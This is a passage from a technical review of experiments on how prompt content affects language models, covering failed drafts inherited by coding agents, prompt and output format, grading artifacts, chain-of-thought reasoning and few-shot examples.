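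Finally, the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on 80,000 examples, half of starting again after finding an error and half of reusing a correct draft. With a wrong draft in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the same olympiad problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the next year's problems. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts, even though half the examples were meant to preserve that ability.

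### Unfinished work that looks finished

Coding agents face a harder version of this situation, because they may not be told that the earlier attempt failed. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 attempts at programming and system tasks in which an agent had declared its work complete although the hidden tests still failed. Other agents then received the original request and the files as the first agent had left them. They also attempted the same tasks from the original files, with the same tests and limits.

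This comparison is much cleaner than OR-Space's comparison of building and revising, because the request and the correct result stay the same. The table covers 90 tasks in code repositories.

| Model | Success from original files | Success from failed work | Inherited lines kept in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 97.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 95.7% |
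| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 91.1% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 86.4% |

The losses range from 20.6 to 53.5 points. They also changed the ranking. Gemini and GLM were the two best models with the original files, but GPT and Qwen beat them when the models had to continue failed work. On 21 further tasks that involved a whole computer system, each of the five models lost 20.6 to 34.9 points, or about four to seven tasks.

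The losses are surprising because most of the inherited work was nearly complete. In the repositories, the median attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The new agents passed 73% to 88% of the remaining tests when they started from the original files, but only 14% to 48% when they started from the failed work. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start.

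Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias. Agents treat the existing work as a definition of what is left to do instead of checking it against the request. The clearest sign is in files that the reference solution changes but the first agent left alone. Agents changed at least one such file in 40% to 48% of runs when they started from the original files, but in only 7% to 15% when they started from the failed work, although they often opened these files. No agent discarded the inherited changes and started again.

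In one task, an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash had to add an encryption package. The code it inherited failed eleven hidden tests, all of which the same model had passed when it started from the original files. The agent reviewed the inherited changes, ran the visible tests, which passed, and submitted after 43 steps without changing any files.

The agents had some reason to keep the earlier changes, which appeared as unsaved work in the project's version history and could have belonged to the user. The experiment also did not test a prompt that warned that the earlier attempt had failed. Such a warning might recover part of the loss, but the results for GPT-6 Sol suggest that it would not recover all of it. In 11 of the 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, this model identified a defect in the inherited code and tried to repair it, but still failed.

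### Repairing a program or writing a new one

For short programs, writing a new solution is often a realistic alternative to repairing the old one. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, compared the two on Codeforces contest problems, using 356 incorrect programs that people had submitted and later corrected. The models received either the problem alone or the problem and the incorrect program, with a request to fix it.

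Averaged over all 356 cases, GPT-5.1 solved about 96% from scratch and 89% by repair, GPT-5 mini solved 90% and 83%, and GPT-5 nano solved 90% and 76%. When the human correction had changed very little of the program, GPT-5.1 did slightly better by repair (95%) than from scratch (93%).

However, the repair prompt also told models to change as few lines as possible and said they would lose points for each changed line. A model might therefore identify the whole method as wrong and still try to repair it. A longer prompt, tuned to preserve more of the original code, lowered GPT-5.1's success further, to about 84%. This suggests that the demand for small edits causes at least part of the loss. Memorised solutions to these public problems would also help models more when writing a new program than when repairing an unfamiliar one. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give models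 the incorrect program and let them repair or replace it freely.

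## Prompt format and answers the grader cannot read

A prompt's layout may affect how well a model interprets the problem. A required answer format may affect how the model works through the problem and whether the grader can read the result. Experiments on format have to measure these effects separately.

### Colons, spaces and capital letters

The best-known early evidence comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers varied only the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style of prompts for 53 classification or multiple-choice tasks, none of which involved writing code. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. For each task, they measured the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

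With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The often-quoted 76 points is the largest spread for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Trying more formats can widen a spread but never narrow it, so these figures show the extremes among the formats tried, not the typical effect of changing a prompt.

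In one task, a small Llama 2 model sorted passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Unreadable answers can't explain this gap, because the grader simply took the valid option to which the model gave the highest probability. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked how the written answer began, 24% of single format changes, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% under the probability method. Reading errors therefore added to the sensitivity but did not cause all of it.

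No format was best for every model. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least 2 points, changing the format reversed that lead about 14% of the time.

### Grading the same answers again

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading. They tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompt templates and graded the answers both with fixed rules and with a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B under the fixed rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model graded the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

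For multiple-choice questions, the fixed rule compared the probabilities of the options, as Sclar and colleagues had done. A model can give the wrong letter the highest probability and still write the correct answer when it responds freely. The large early spreads may therefore be weak evidence of how those models would behave in ordinary use.

The improvement was smaller on harder questions. For the same four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. The paper's higher GPQA figure of 0.90 includes three more models. On competition mathematics, the judge made almost no difference because the fixed rules already recognised equivalent expressions. A careful parser can therefore work as well as the judge where answers follow exact rules.

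Individual results again changed even though the averages were stable. Human readers checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 of the mathematics questions under all 12 templates, and the result differed between templates for 32% of the questions.

A language model that grades answers is also sensitive to how its own prompt is worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models equivalent judging instructions in different words and asked them to choose the better of two responses to each of ten questions. The preferred response changed on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and on three for GPT-4.1-mini. Choosing the better response is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution. But *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) also reports that minor wording changes can shift a judge's alignment score by 1 to 5 points, which is as large as many of the format effects a judge might be used to measure.

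### Measuring readability separately

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured accuracy and readability side by side. The experiment used five wrappers, which are templates placed around the same question:

- a request for the answer alone
- a JSON object with a single field
- lines that each hold a label and a value
- such lines between explicit start and end markers
- some reasoning followed by a final answer line

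Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven tasks, five times with each wrapper, for a total of 140,000 answers. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice, and one was GSM8K.

Let A be the share of all responses that the grader marks correct, and P the share from which it can extract an answer. The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the highest A across the five wrappers minus the lowest. The Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same difference for P. The table gives the averages over the seven tasks, in percentage points.

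| Model | FSI (range of accuracy) | PSI (range of readable answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Longer wrappers add tokens, so Mehta padded every prompt for a task with blank space to the same number of characters. Models split blank space into tokens in different ways, which left a median difference of 4.1% in token count. For prompts that differed by no more than 5%, the average FSI was 39.4 points, compared with 39.1 for all prompts. Prompt length therefore probably did not cause the differences.

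Phi-4's accuracy varies across prompt formats mostly because the grader can read its answers in some formats and not in others. With the JSON wrapper, 85.3% of its answers began with a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code in Markdown. The grader could read only 2.8% of the answers and marked 0.7% correct. Removing the fence before grading might have revealed many more correct answers.

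### Two wrappers and a 17-point gap

A made-up example shows how the two measures fit together.

| Wrapper | Readable answers | Correct among the readable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76.0% |
| B | 70% | 84% | 58.8% |

Wrapper B scores 17.2 points lower entirely because the grader can read only 70% of its answers, compared with 95% for the other wrapper. This difference lowers its score by (0.95 − 0.70) × 80 = 20 points. Its readable answers are correct more often, by 4 percentage points, which raises its score by 0.70 × 4 = 2.8 points.

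Nobody knows how many of the unreadable answers are correct, so this doesn't prove that B helps the model solve problems. Out of 100 answers from B, the grader marks about 59 correct and can't read about 30. If 25 of those 30 are right, B's true score is about 84%. If models tend to produce unreadable answers on hard questions, perhaps only 10 are right, and the true score is about 69%. A's true score must lie between 76% and 81%, so B could be better or worse than A. Only a second grading with a more tolerant reader can show which is better, though it can't recover a result from an answer that stopped before the model reached one.

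Mehta did not publish such a regrading of the fenced answers. The paper relies instead on a regression, in which a 10-point rise in readability goes with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. But the grader counts every unreadable answer as wrong, so the scoring itself creates part of this link.

The experiment is also a limited guide to code tasks because it allowed only 24 tokens per answer, which leaves almost no room for reasoning, and tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Qwen's small range may also be mostly chance. With 1,000 independent answers per wrapper and an accuracy of 80%, the best and worst of five equally good wrappers would differ by about 2.9 points on average, though using the same questions for every wrapper lowers this figure somewhat.

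### HumanEval in different layouts

Layout made little difference in a test of code generation. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) converted the HumanEval problems to JSON, Markdown and YAML, keeping the original wording and spelling mistakes. For a fifth version, a small Mistral model rewrote the problem descriptions to make them clearer. GPT-4o then attempted every problem ten times in each version.

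| Version | Average pass rate | Problems failed all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.6% | 3.7% |
| JSON | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 4.9% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten by Mistral | 74.8% | 18.3% |

None of the three new layouts differed significantly from the original. The statistical test compared the versions as separate sets of problems rather than problem by problem, so it could have missed a small effect. Averages can also hide individual answers that flip between right and wrong, as with the typing errors and missing colons in LiveCodeBench problems. Still, a layout effect as large as the one found with Llama 2 would have been obvious.

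The rewritten version did much worse, but it changed more than the layout, and the researchers checked only a sample of the new descriptions. About 30 problems failed all ten times, compared with 6 in the original version, which suggests that some rewritten descriptions contained errors or had lost information. Trying to clarify a prompt can therefore lower accuracy more than an untidy layout does.

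### JSON, personas and urgency

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* varied the required answer format instead of the input layout. It combined three format requirements (none, JSON or XML) with three personas and three levels of urgency, for a total of 27 prompts. The problems came from HumanEval+, which adds hundreds of tests to each HumanEval problem. The table gives the average pass@1 for each format over its nine prompts.

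| Model | No required format | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 75.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |

The two older models scored nearly 3 points lower with JSON but improved with XML. The GPT-4.1 models' scores changed by no more than 1 point. Part of the drop with JSON could come from extraction, because a program inside a JSON string must encode every line break as an escape sequence. Pass rates fell to nearly zero when the grader did not decode these sequences correctly, so the researchers added a decoding step.

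The paper's main claim is that constraints lower accuracy more in combination than their separate effects predict. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.2% with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency, 12.2 points below the predicted 85.4%. But it scored 73.8% with no constraints, so it solved only one fewer problem out of 164 with all three.

The shortfall depends heavily on that bare score. The prediction adds the gain from each constraint alone to the bare score B. If J, E and U are the scores with only JSON, only the expert persona and only the urgency note, the prediction is B + (J − B) + (E − B) + (U − B) = J + E + U − 2B. A bare score that is 3 points too low by chance therefore makes the prediction 6 points too high. GPT-4o-mini averaged about 78.5% over all 27 prompts, so its bare score looks low. All eight combinations of three constraints fell short of their predictions, but they are not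 eight independent pieces of evidence because every prediction uses the same bare score.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini solved 59.8% of the problems with the bare prompt, 88.6% with JSON and 88.1% with XML. The researchers attribute the gain to its hidden reasoning, but the model also reasons with the bare prompt. It scored at least 77% with every other prompt, including those that added only a persona or a note of urgency. The bare-prompt score may be low because the grader failed to extract code from many of the model's free-form replies, but this is a guess, since the published scores don't separate extraction failures from faulty programs.

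### Format with many rules or long documents

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested whether format matters more as prompts grow. In one experiment, five models had to write short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as including certain words or using an exact number of paragraphs. The rules were presented as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and a program checked the essays against them.

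The share of essays that met every rule fell to nearly zero at 80 rules in every format. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 93.8% with 10 rules, 23.8% with 40 and zero with 80. This all-or-nothing score exaggerates the decline in how well the model followed individual rules. If the model followed each rule independently, the first two figures would mean that it followed 99.4% of the rules when given 10 and 96.5% when given 40. At 96.5% per rule, about 6% of essays would meet all 80.

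Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text. With 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message changed compliance by up to 8.7 points, but it helped two models and hurt two others. The largest format effect was in Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose compliance with 40 rules was 18.1 points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain text. Many of the affected responses contained no essay to grade, only the end of what looked like the model's own check of the rules.

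A separate experiment asked the models to find facts about invented places, guilds and creatures in documents of up to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, format made almost no difference. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other formats. The plain-text version was the shortest, so length can't explain the gap. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text (86.7%) and worst with Markdown and prose (66.7% each). Each figure comes from only 20 questions asked three times. Three quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers from Markdown were statements that the information was insufficient, so part of the gap reflects how readily the model declined to answer.

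These tasks involved essays and lookup, not code. The results give no reason to convert a short prompt to Markdown, but they suggest comparing formats when a prompt nears the model's context limit.

### Large JSON from tools

Agents often receive data in formats not designed for language models. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about JSON returned by real services for hotels, car rentals, shoes and financial filings. The average length of the JSON responses ranged from about 24,000 to 74,000 characters across services. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old.

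To test whether the extra data caused errors, the researchers kept only the fields needed by the program that computes each correct answer. This cut the average response from 60,968 characters to 5,056 and raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. An ordinary system couldn't make this cut, because the needed fields aren't known in advance. The cut also does part of the model's work by choosing fields for it. One hotel response had three fields called "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", and a model that sees only the right one can't pick the wrong one. The gain therefore combines the effects of shorter text, a simpler structure and fewer plausible alternatives.

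Cutting the prompt more crudely lowered accuracy in another test, in which models wrote Python code to extract the answer from a response. The prompt contained the full response, a shortened version with one example from each list, or only a description of its structure. The full response worked best and the description alone worked worst. The description might state that a price is text, for instance, but not that every price begins with "USD", which the code has to remove. Irrelevant records can therefore contain a fact that the program needs.

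Writing code itself also helped when a question required filtering or combining records. When GPT-4o wrote code instead of answering directly, 40% of the questions that combined records went from wrong to right and 2% went from right to wrong. On simple lookups, 1% improved and 14% got worse. Some of the advantage of code comes from cleaner output, because the grader required an exact match and models more often added extra words when they answered directly.

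### The dispute over required output formats

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that requiring answers in JSON, XML or YAML worsened models' reasoning, and that stricter requirements worsened it further. One suspected cause was constrained decoding, which enforces a format by blocking every token that would break it. If a model's preferred next token is blocked, it must choose another, which may make the rest of the answer worse.

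In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles with four formats. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Unreadable answers are an unlikely cause of the loss. Enforcement raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free-form answers. The graders also searched badly formatted answers for a result, and a language model judged the mathematics answers.

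The more likely cause is that the models reasoned less. In 71% of the comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-form one. Having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Hidden reasoning before the formatted answer also removed most of the accuracy loss on these tasks. The two-step method sometimes scored well above the free-form baseline, so the second step may also correct errors or make the answers easier to grade.

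Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average from the request alone. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found the opposite for Haiku 4.5 on hard competition mathematics. Fan also used a control prompt that requested the same details as the JSON prompt, but in ordinary prose.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
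| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The two results for Haiku are compatible because the JSON requests were very different. Lee and colleagues asked for two fields, the reasoning and the answer. Fan's request was 1,774 characters long and asked for details including the known values, the approach, and every step with a check. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss in accuracy to answers that ran out of tokens. Fan reports no unreadable answers, but the grader takes the last number in a response when it finds no final answer, so it would count an unfinished solution as wrong rather than unreadable.

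GPT-4o-mini's loss is better evidence of harm to reasoning, since it remained at 28 points when the model had four times as many tokens and finished every answer. Asking for valid JSON without the long list of fields lowered this model's score by only 9 points, which could be chance. When Fan forced it to answer through a tool call, it wrote no reasoning first and solved 10% of the problems.

Fan argues that even the strongest models lose accuracy when a task is hard enough, citing Claude Opus 4.7's fall from 96.2% to 91.0% on olympiad-style problems, a net loss of 7 out of 133. That loss would be statistically significant only if almost no problem changed from wrong to right. Other recent evidence points to small effects. Fan reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

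*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that when the prompt, the grader and the enforced rules all specify the same format, blocking invalid tokens should remove only answers that would have failed anyway. In its experiments with matched prompts and formats, enforcement consistently raised accuracy, although reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning freely. Lee and colleagues instead measured a small loss, but their graders also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, so enforcement had less room to raise accuracy.

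A short schema is unlikely to lower accuracy much if the model can reason before it fills in the fields and has enough tokens to finish. A long schema that makes the model split its reasoning across many fields is riskier, especially for a smaller model on a hard problem.

Formal languages are a partly different case because a correct answer must also have correct syntax. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to code, and cite work in which enforcing a grammar improved translation of text into logic. Enforcing a TLA+ grammar could have blocked the stray semicolons described earlier, but it would not have stopped a model from writing a syntactically valid specification of the wrong system.

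## Solved examples and reasoning steps as added context

A language model adds to its own context when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 to make models do this. Their prompts contained solved examples with the steps written out, while later prompts often just tell the model to think step by step.

Written steps help because a model can use all earlier tokens when it produces the next one. To answer the workshop problem with a single number, it would have to find the best plan and add up the profit in the little computation behind one or two tokens. If it first writes "x = 6" and "y = 4", it then only has to work out 3 × 6 + 2 × 4. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work that supports this explanation by showing that written steps let a model carry out calculations in which each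 stage needs the result of the one before.

The same mechanism can spread errors. If the model overlooks the shared limit and writes "y = 10", it will answer 38 instead of 26. Similarly, wrong drafts in the prompt led models to repeat the drafts' mistakes. Reasoning steps also put more text between the task and the answer.

### Steps before a constraint model

In the *Text2Zinc* experiment, GPT-4 wrote MiniZinc programs for 63 optimisation problems. The prompt that combined reasoning with examples of the data produced the most correct answers (25.39%). In another method, the model wrote the variables, constraints and objective separately and then combined them. More of those programs ran (60.31%), but fewer gave correct answers (22.22%). The table gives the results as numbers of problems.

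| Prompt | Programs that ran | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, no reasoning | 23 | 12 |
| Examples and a knowledge graph, no reasoning | 22 | 7 |
| Reasoning, no examples | 27 | 11 |
| Reasoning and examples | 37 | 16 |
| Reasoning, examples and data shape | 35 | 13 |
| Task split into parts | 38 | 14 |

Splitting the task and reasoning with examples differed by one program that ran and two right answers, which is no evidence that either method is better. Adding reasoning to a prompt with examples raised the number of programs that ran from 23 to 37, which is unlikely to be chance. It also raised the number of right answers from 12 to 16, but that could be chance. The knowledge graph, a structured outline of the problem's parts, may have lowered the number of right answers, but that difference is also small.

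Sarkar (2026) found a larger benefit in *From Errors to Proofs*. The study tested the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on 77 constraint problems, including timetables, seating plans and work rosters. A correct answer was a plan that obeyed every rule or, if none existed, a statement that there was none. The model answered 57 problems correctly when it responded directly and 76 when it reasoned first. When responding directly, it also invented plans for 3 of the 14 problems that had no solution, but it invented none when it reasoned first.

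Reasoning also did better than translating the problems into a formal language for a solver, which gave 65 correct results. All 12 failures of the translation method were on work roster problems, where the model had to write rules that count workers. Letting the model repair its translations fixed four of these failures.

The text that the model received for such repairs could greatly affect its answers. In Sarkar's tests, a weaker model invented solutions to 79% of the impossible problems when it received only the solver's error message, but to 7% when the message listed the smallest set of constraints that could not all hold together. From the longer message, the model could infer that either one of these constraints was wrong or the problem had no solution.

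### Inferring a rule from examples

Reasoning lowered accuracy when models had to discover a rule from examples. Zheng and colleagues tested 16 models on nine sets of these tasks, using number lists, grids of symbols and invented languages. The examples showed only inputs and outputs. Models were 5.10 percentage points more accurate when they answered directly than when they reasoned first, and the gap widened as the number of examples grew.

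In one task, the rule is to keep only the numbers after the first zero, so 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 becomes 53, 73. In its reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B described a different rule, about numbers that are larger than the next one. For a new list, the program it wrote for that rule would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model's final answer was 53, 40, 93, which is correct.

Such cases were common in one of the invented languages. Models found the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.32% of the tasks, but 16.65% of their answers after reasoning were right. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models can pick up a pattern without being able to state it, and that a wrong explanation then interferes with this ability.

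They also suspected that the reasoning steps do harm by separating the examples from the answer, and tested this in two ways with six models.

- In the dummy-text test, the model wrote something irrelevant before answering. It either recited one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number between 50 and 400. This put about 150 to 1,200 tokens between the examples and the answer.
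- In the reordering test, the researchers took the model's own reasoning, removed its conclusion and placed it before the examples. The model then answered directly, with the examples close to the answer again.

Accuracy generally fell as the dummy text grew longer, and it rose substantially when the reasoning came before the examples. Both results suggest that distance is a cause, but it can't be the only cause. On two of the collections, models did better after dummy text than after their own reasoning, even when the dummy text was longer. They also did worse with the reordered reasoning than with no reasoning, so the content of the reasoning apparently did some harm too.

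In the reordering test, removing the conclusion may have helped as much as moving the text, because the model no longer had a wrong answer to repeat. A version that removed the conclusion but left the reasoning in place would separate the two effects. The main comparison required the reasoning to go inside a JSON field. Requests for JSON lowered the accuracy of open models in the experiments on output format, so some of the 5.10 points may come from the format.

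### Instructions with exact rules

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found a similar loss in instruction following. Their main test was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Llama 3 8B satisfied 75.2% of the rules when it answered directly and 59.0% when it reasoned first. Nearly all the other models also did worse, but the strongest lost little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2%. Llama's 16-point drop is far from typical even for Llama itself, which lost only 0.9 points on ComplexBench, a second set with more complicated instructions.

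The researchers read the answers to see what had changed. After reasoning, models often focused on the content and neglected a simple rule, or broke one by adding something helpful, such as an English translation in an answer meant to be entirely in another language. In other cases reasoning helped models follow the rules, for example by producing valid JSON or using a rare letter often enough.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured how much attention the model gave to the rules while it wrote its answer. If a_j is the attention weight of token j, and C is the set of prompt tokens that state the rules, the constraint attention at one step is the average weight of the tokens in C:

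α = (1/|C|) × Σ a_j, summed over the tokens j in C

They averaged α over all steps of the answer and subtracted the value with reasoning from the value without it. The difference was usually positive, meaning the rules received less attention after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop was larger on average where reasoning had made the answer worse.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because the weights of all earlier tokens add up to 1 and each token's share tends to shrink as the text grows. A model that spreads its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt gives each token a weight of 0.01. After 300 more tokens of reasoning, each weight is 0.0025, even though the model doesn't favour anything else over the rules. The larger drop in the failed cases is better evidence, but it is still a correlation in a very small model. If dilution were the main cause, longer reasoning should also have done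 more harm, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between its length and the results.

They also trained a separate classifier for each model to predict when reasoning would help. It raised Llama 3 8B's score to 69.7% on the half of the prompts kept for testing. That is still lower than the 75.2% the model scored on the full set without reasoning, so never using reasoning might have been the simpler remedy.

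### More examples, mixed results

In the same study, Li and colleagues tried to prevent the losses by adding four solved examples, each with an instruction, corrected reasoning and a correct answer. They describe the effect as a modest improvement, but their scores for individual models show very large losses as well as gains.

| Model (IFEval) | Direct answer | Reasoning | Reasoning with four examples |
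|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 32.0% |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Llama 3.1 70B lost almost 33 points here but gained 6.6 on ComplexBench with three examples. The paper doesn't examine the answers that produced these losses.

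*When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues, 2025) tested three Gemini models on translating programs between six languages, with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 randomly chosen examples in the prompt. Each model made 6,000 translations with each number of examples.

The paper's main score, labelled pass@1, is only the share of translations that compile. With 25 examples, the score rose from 53.8% to 61.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 57.4% to 61.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each score is based on 6,000 translations, so chance can't explain these gains. With 625 examples, some models scored almost as low as they did with none.

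Whether a translation compiles is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Across all models and prompts, 97% of the translations from C# to C++ compiled, but only about 22% passed all their tests. The share of fully correct translations also declined from its peak as the prompts grew, while runtime errors and wrong outputs increased. This decline gives the paper's claim that correctness peaks at 5 to 25 examples some support beyond the compilation scores, but the paper doesn't give exact figures for it.

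For Gemini 2.0 Flash, going from 25 to 625 examples lengthened the average prompt from about 22,000 tokens to 556,000 and multiplied the estimated price by 21. The results with random examples did not justify that increase, and many of the examples had little to do with the program at hand. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues suggest that closely related examples might do better, but they did not test this. The three models are also old by now.

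Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti likewise report in *Learning to Transform* that more examples did not reliably help when five language models converted software design models from one notation to another. But they ran each combination of language model, task and number of examples only once, so their 45 runs can't show whether extra examples did harm.

### When the model answers the example

In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models of about 8 billion parameters on five kinds of tasks, with and without three solved examples taken from each model's own successful attempts. The examples raised accuracy in seven of the 15 model-task combinations and lowered it in eight.

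The largest drop in accuracy was for Ministral 3 on competition mathematics. The researchers also gave this model longer examples, taken from problems it had solved on some attempts and failed on others.

| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt length | Correct answers | Answers that matched an example's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 87.5% | – |
| Three ordinary examples | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
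| One long example | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three long examples | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |

With three long examples, the model was wrong 73.5% of the time, and most of its wrong answers matched the answer to one of the examples. It had apparently solved the wrong problem, as other models did when researchers put the target problem in the middle of a long prompt. A few matches may be coincidences, but a match rate of 64.3% is far too high to be chance alone.

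The researchers attribute the loss partly to length. However, they chose the long examples for their similarity to the target problem, so the model saw three long problems that resembled the one it had to solve. The table can't show whether the length or the number of similar problems caused the confusion. Clearly marking the target problem might have prevented much of it, and this would be easy to test.

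Another experiment kept the quality of the examples fixed. For each of 318 problems, Zhang and colleagues wrote a reworded version with the same method of solution and used it as a solved example. One such example raised accuracy substantially. Repeating it raised accuracy further at first, but with enough copies the model did worse than with no example. Every copy was correct and relevant, so wrong or irrelevant content can't explain the fall. However, models rarely see many copies of one problem in training, so it might take more examples to cause a fall if they were ordinary ones.

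Examples can raise a model's score without making it better at solving the problems. With three examples, Gemma 4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 67.7% to 77.9%, probably because the examples taught it to put its final answer in the box that the grader expected. Most of its failures without examples were parsing errors, because it often left out the box. When a language model extracted the answers instead, Gemma scored about 91% even before any attempt to improve its prompt.

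The paper mainly examines whether language models can study their own attempts and write better prompts from them. The best of three such methods clearly beat both plain reasoning and solved examples in only five of the 15 combinations. Zhang and colleagues found that short written lessons were safer than whole solutions for Ministral on mathematics, where lessons scored 88.3%. But lessons can lose details that an example preserves, and on a task of finding a name in a list, Qwen3 scored 37.7% with lessons and 46.1% with whole examples.

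### Models that reason unprompted

Asking a model for reasoning steps matters less when it already writes them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured this on 198 graduate-level science questions in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report. They asked each question 25 times with an instruction to think step by step and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly.

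The request raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which had built-in reasoning. Among the models with built-in reasoning, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. These models also took 20% to 80% longer to respond. The larger gains are partly due to a weak baseline, since the direct prompt forbade any explanation. Without either instruction, many of the older models wrote out some steps.

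The request also made some models less consistent. The number of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 34. A model's average accuracy can rise even as it becomes less consistent. For example, suppose a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the others. If reasoning gives it a 60% chance on every question, its average rises from 50% to 60%, but it will almost never answer any question correctly 25 times in a row.

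These were multiple-choice questions, and built-in reasoning may affect formal tasks differently. Zheng and colleagues found that it had no clear advantage in inferring rules. On three of their collections, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% and DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, averaged 26.5%, but R1 used many times more tokens. Irrelevant text in the prompt can also shorten built-in reasoning.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) also used IFEval to evaluate models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. This is a cleaner test than comparing two models or two prompts, because only the reasoning setting changes. An answer passed only if it obeyed all the rules in its prompt.

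| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
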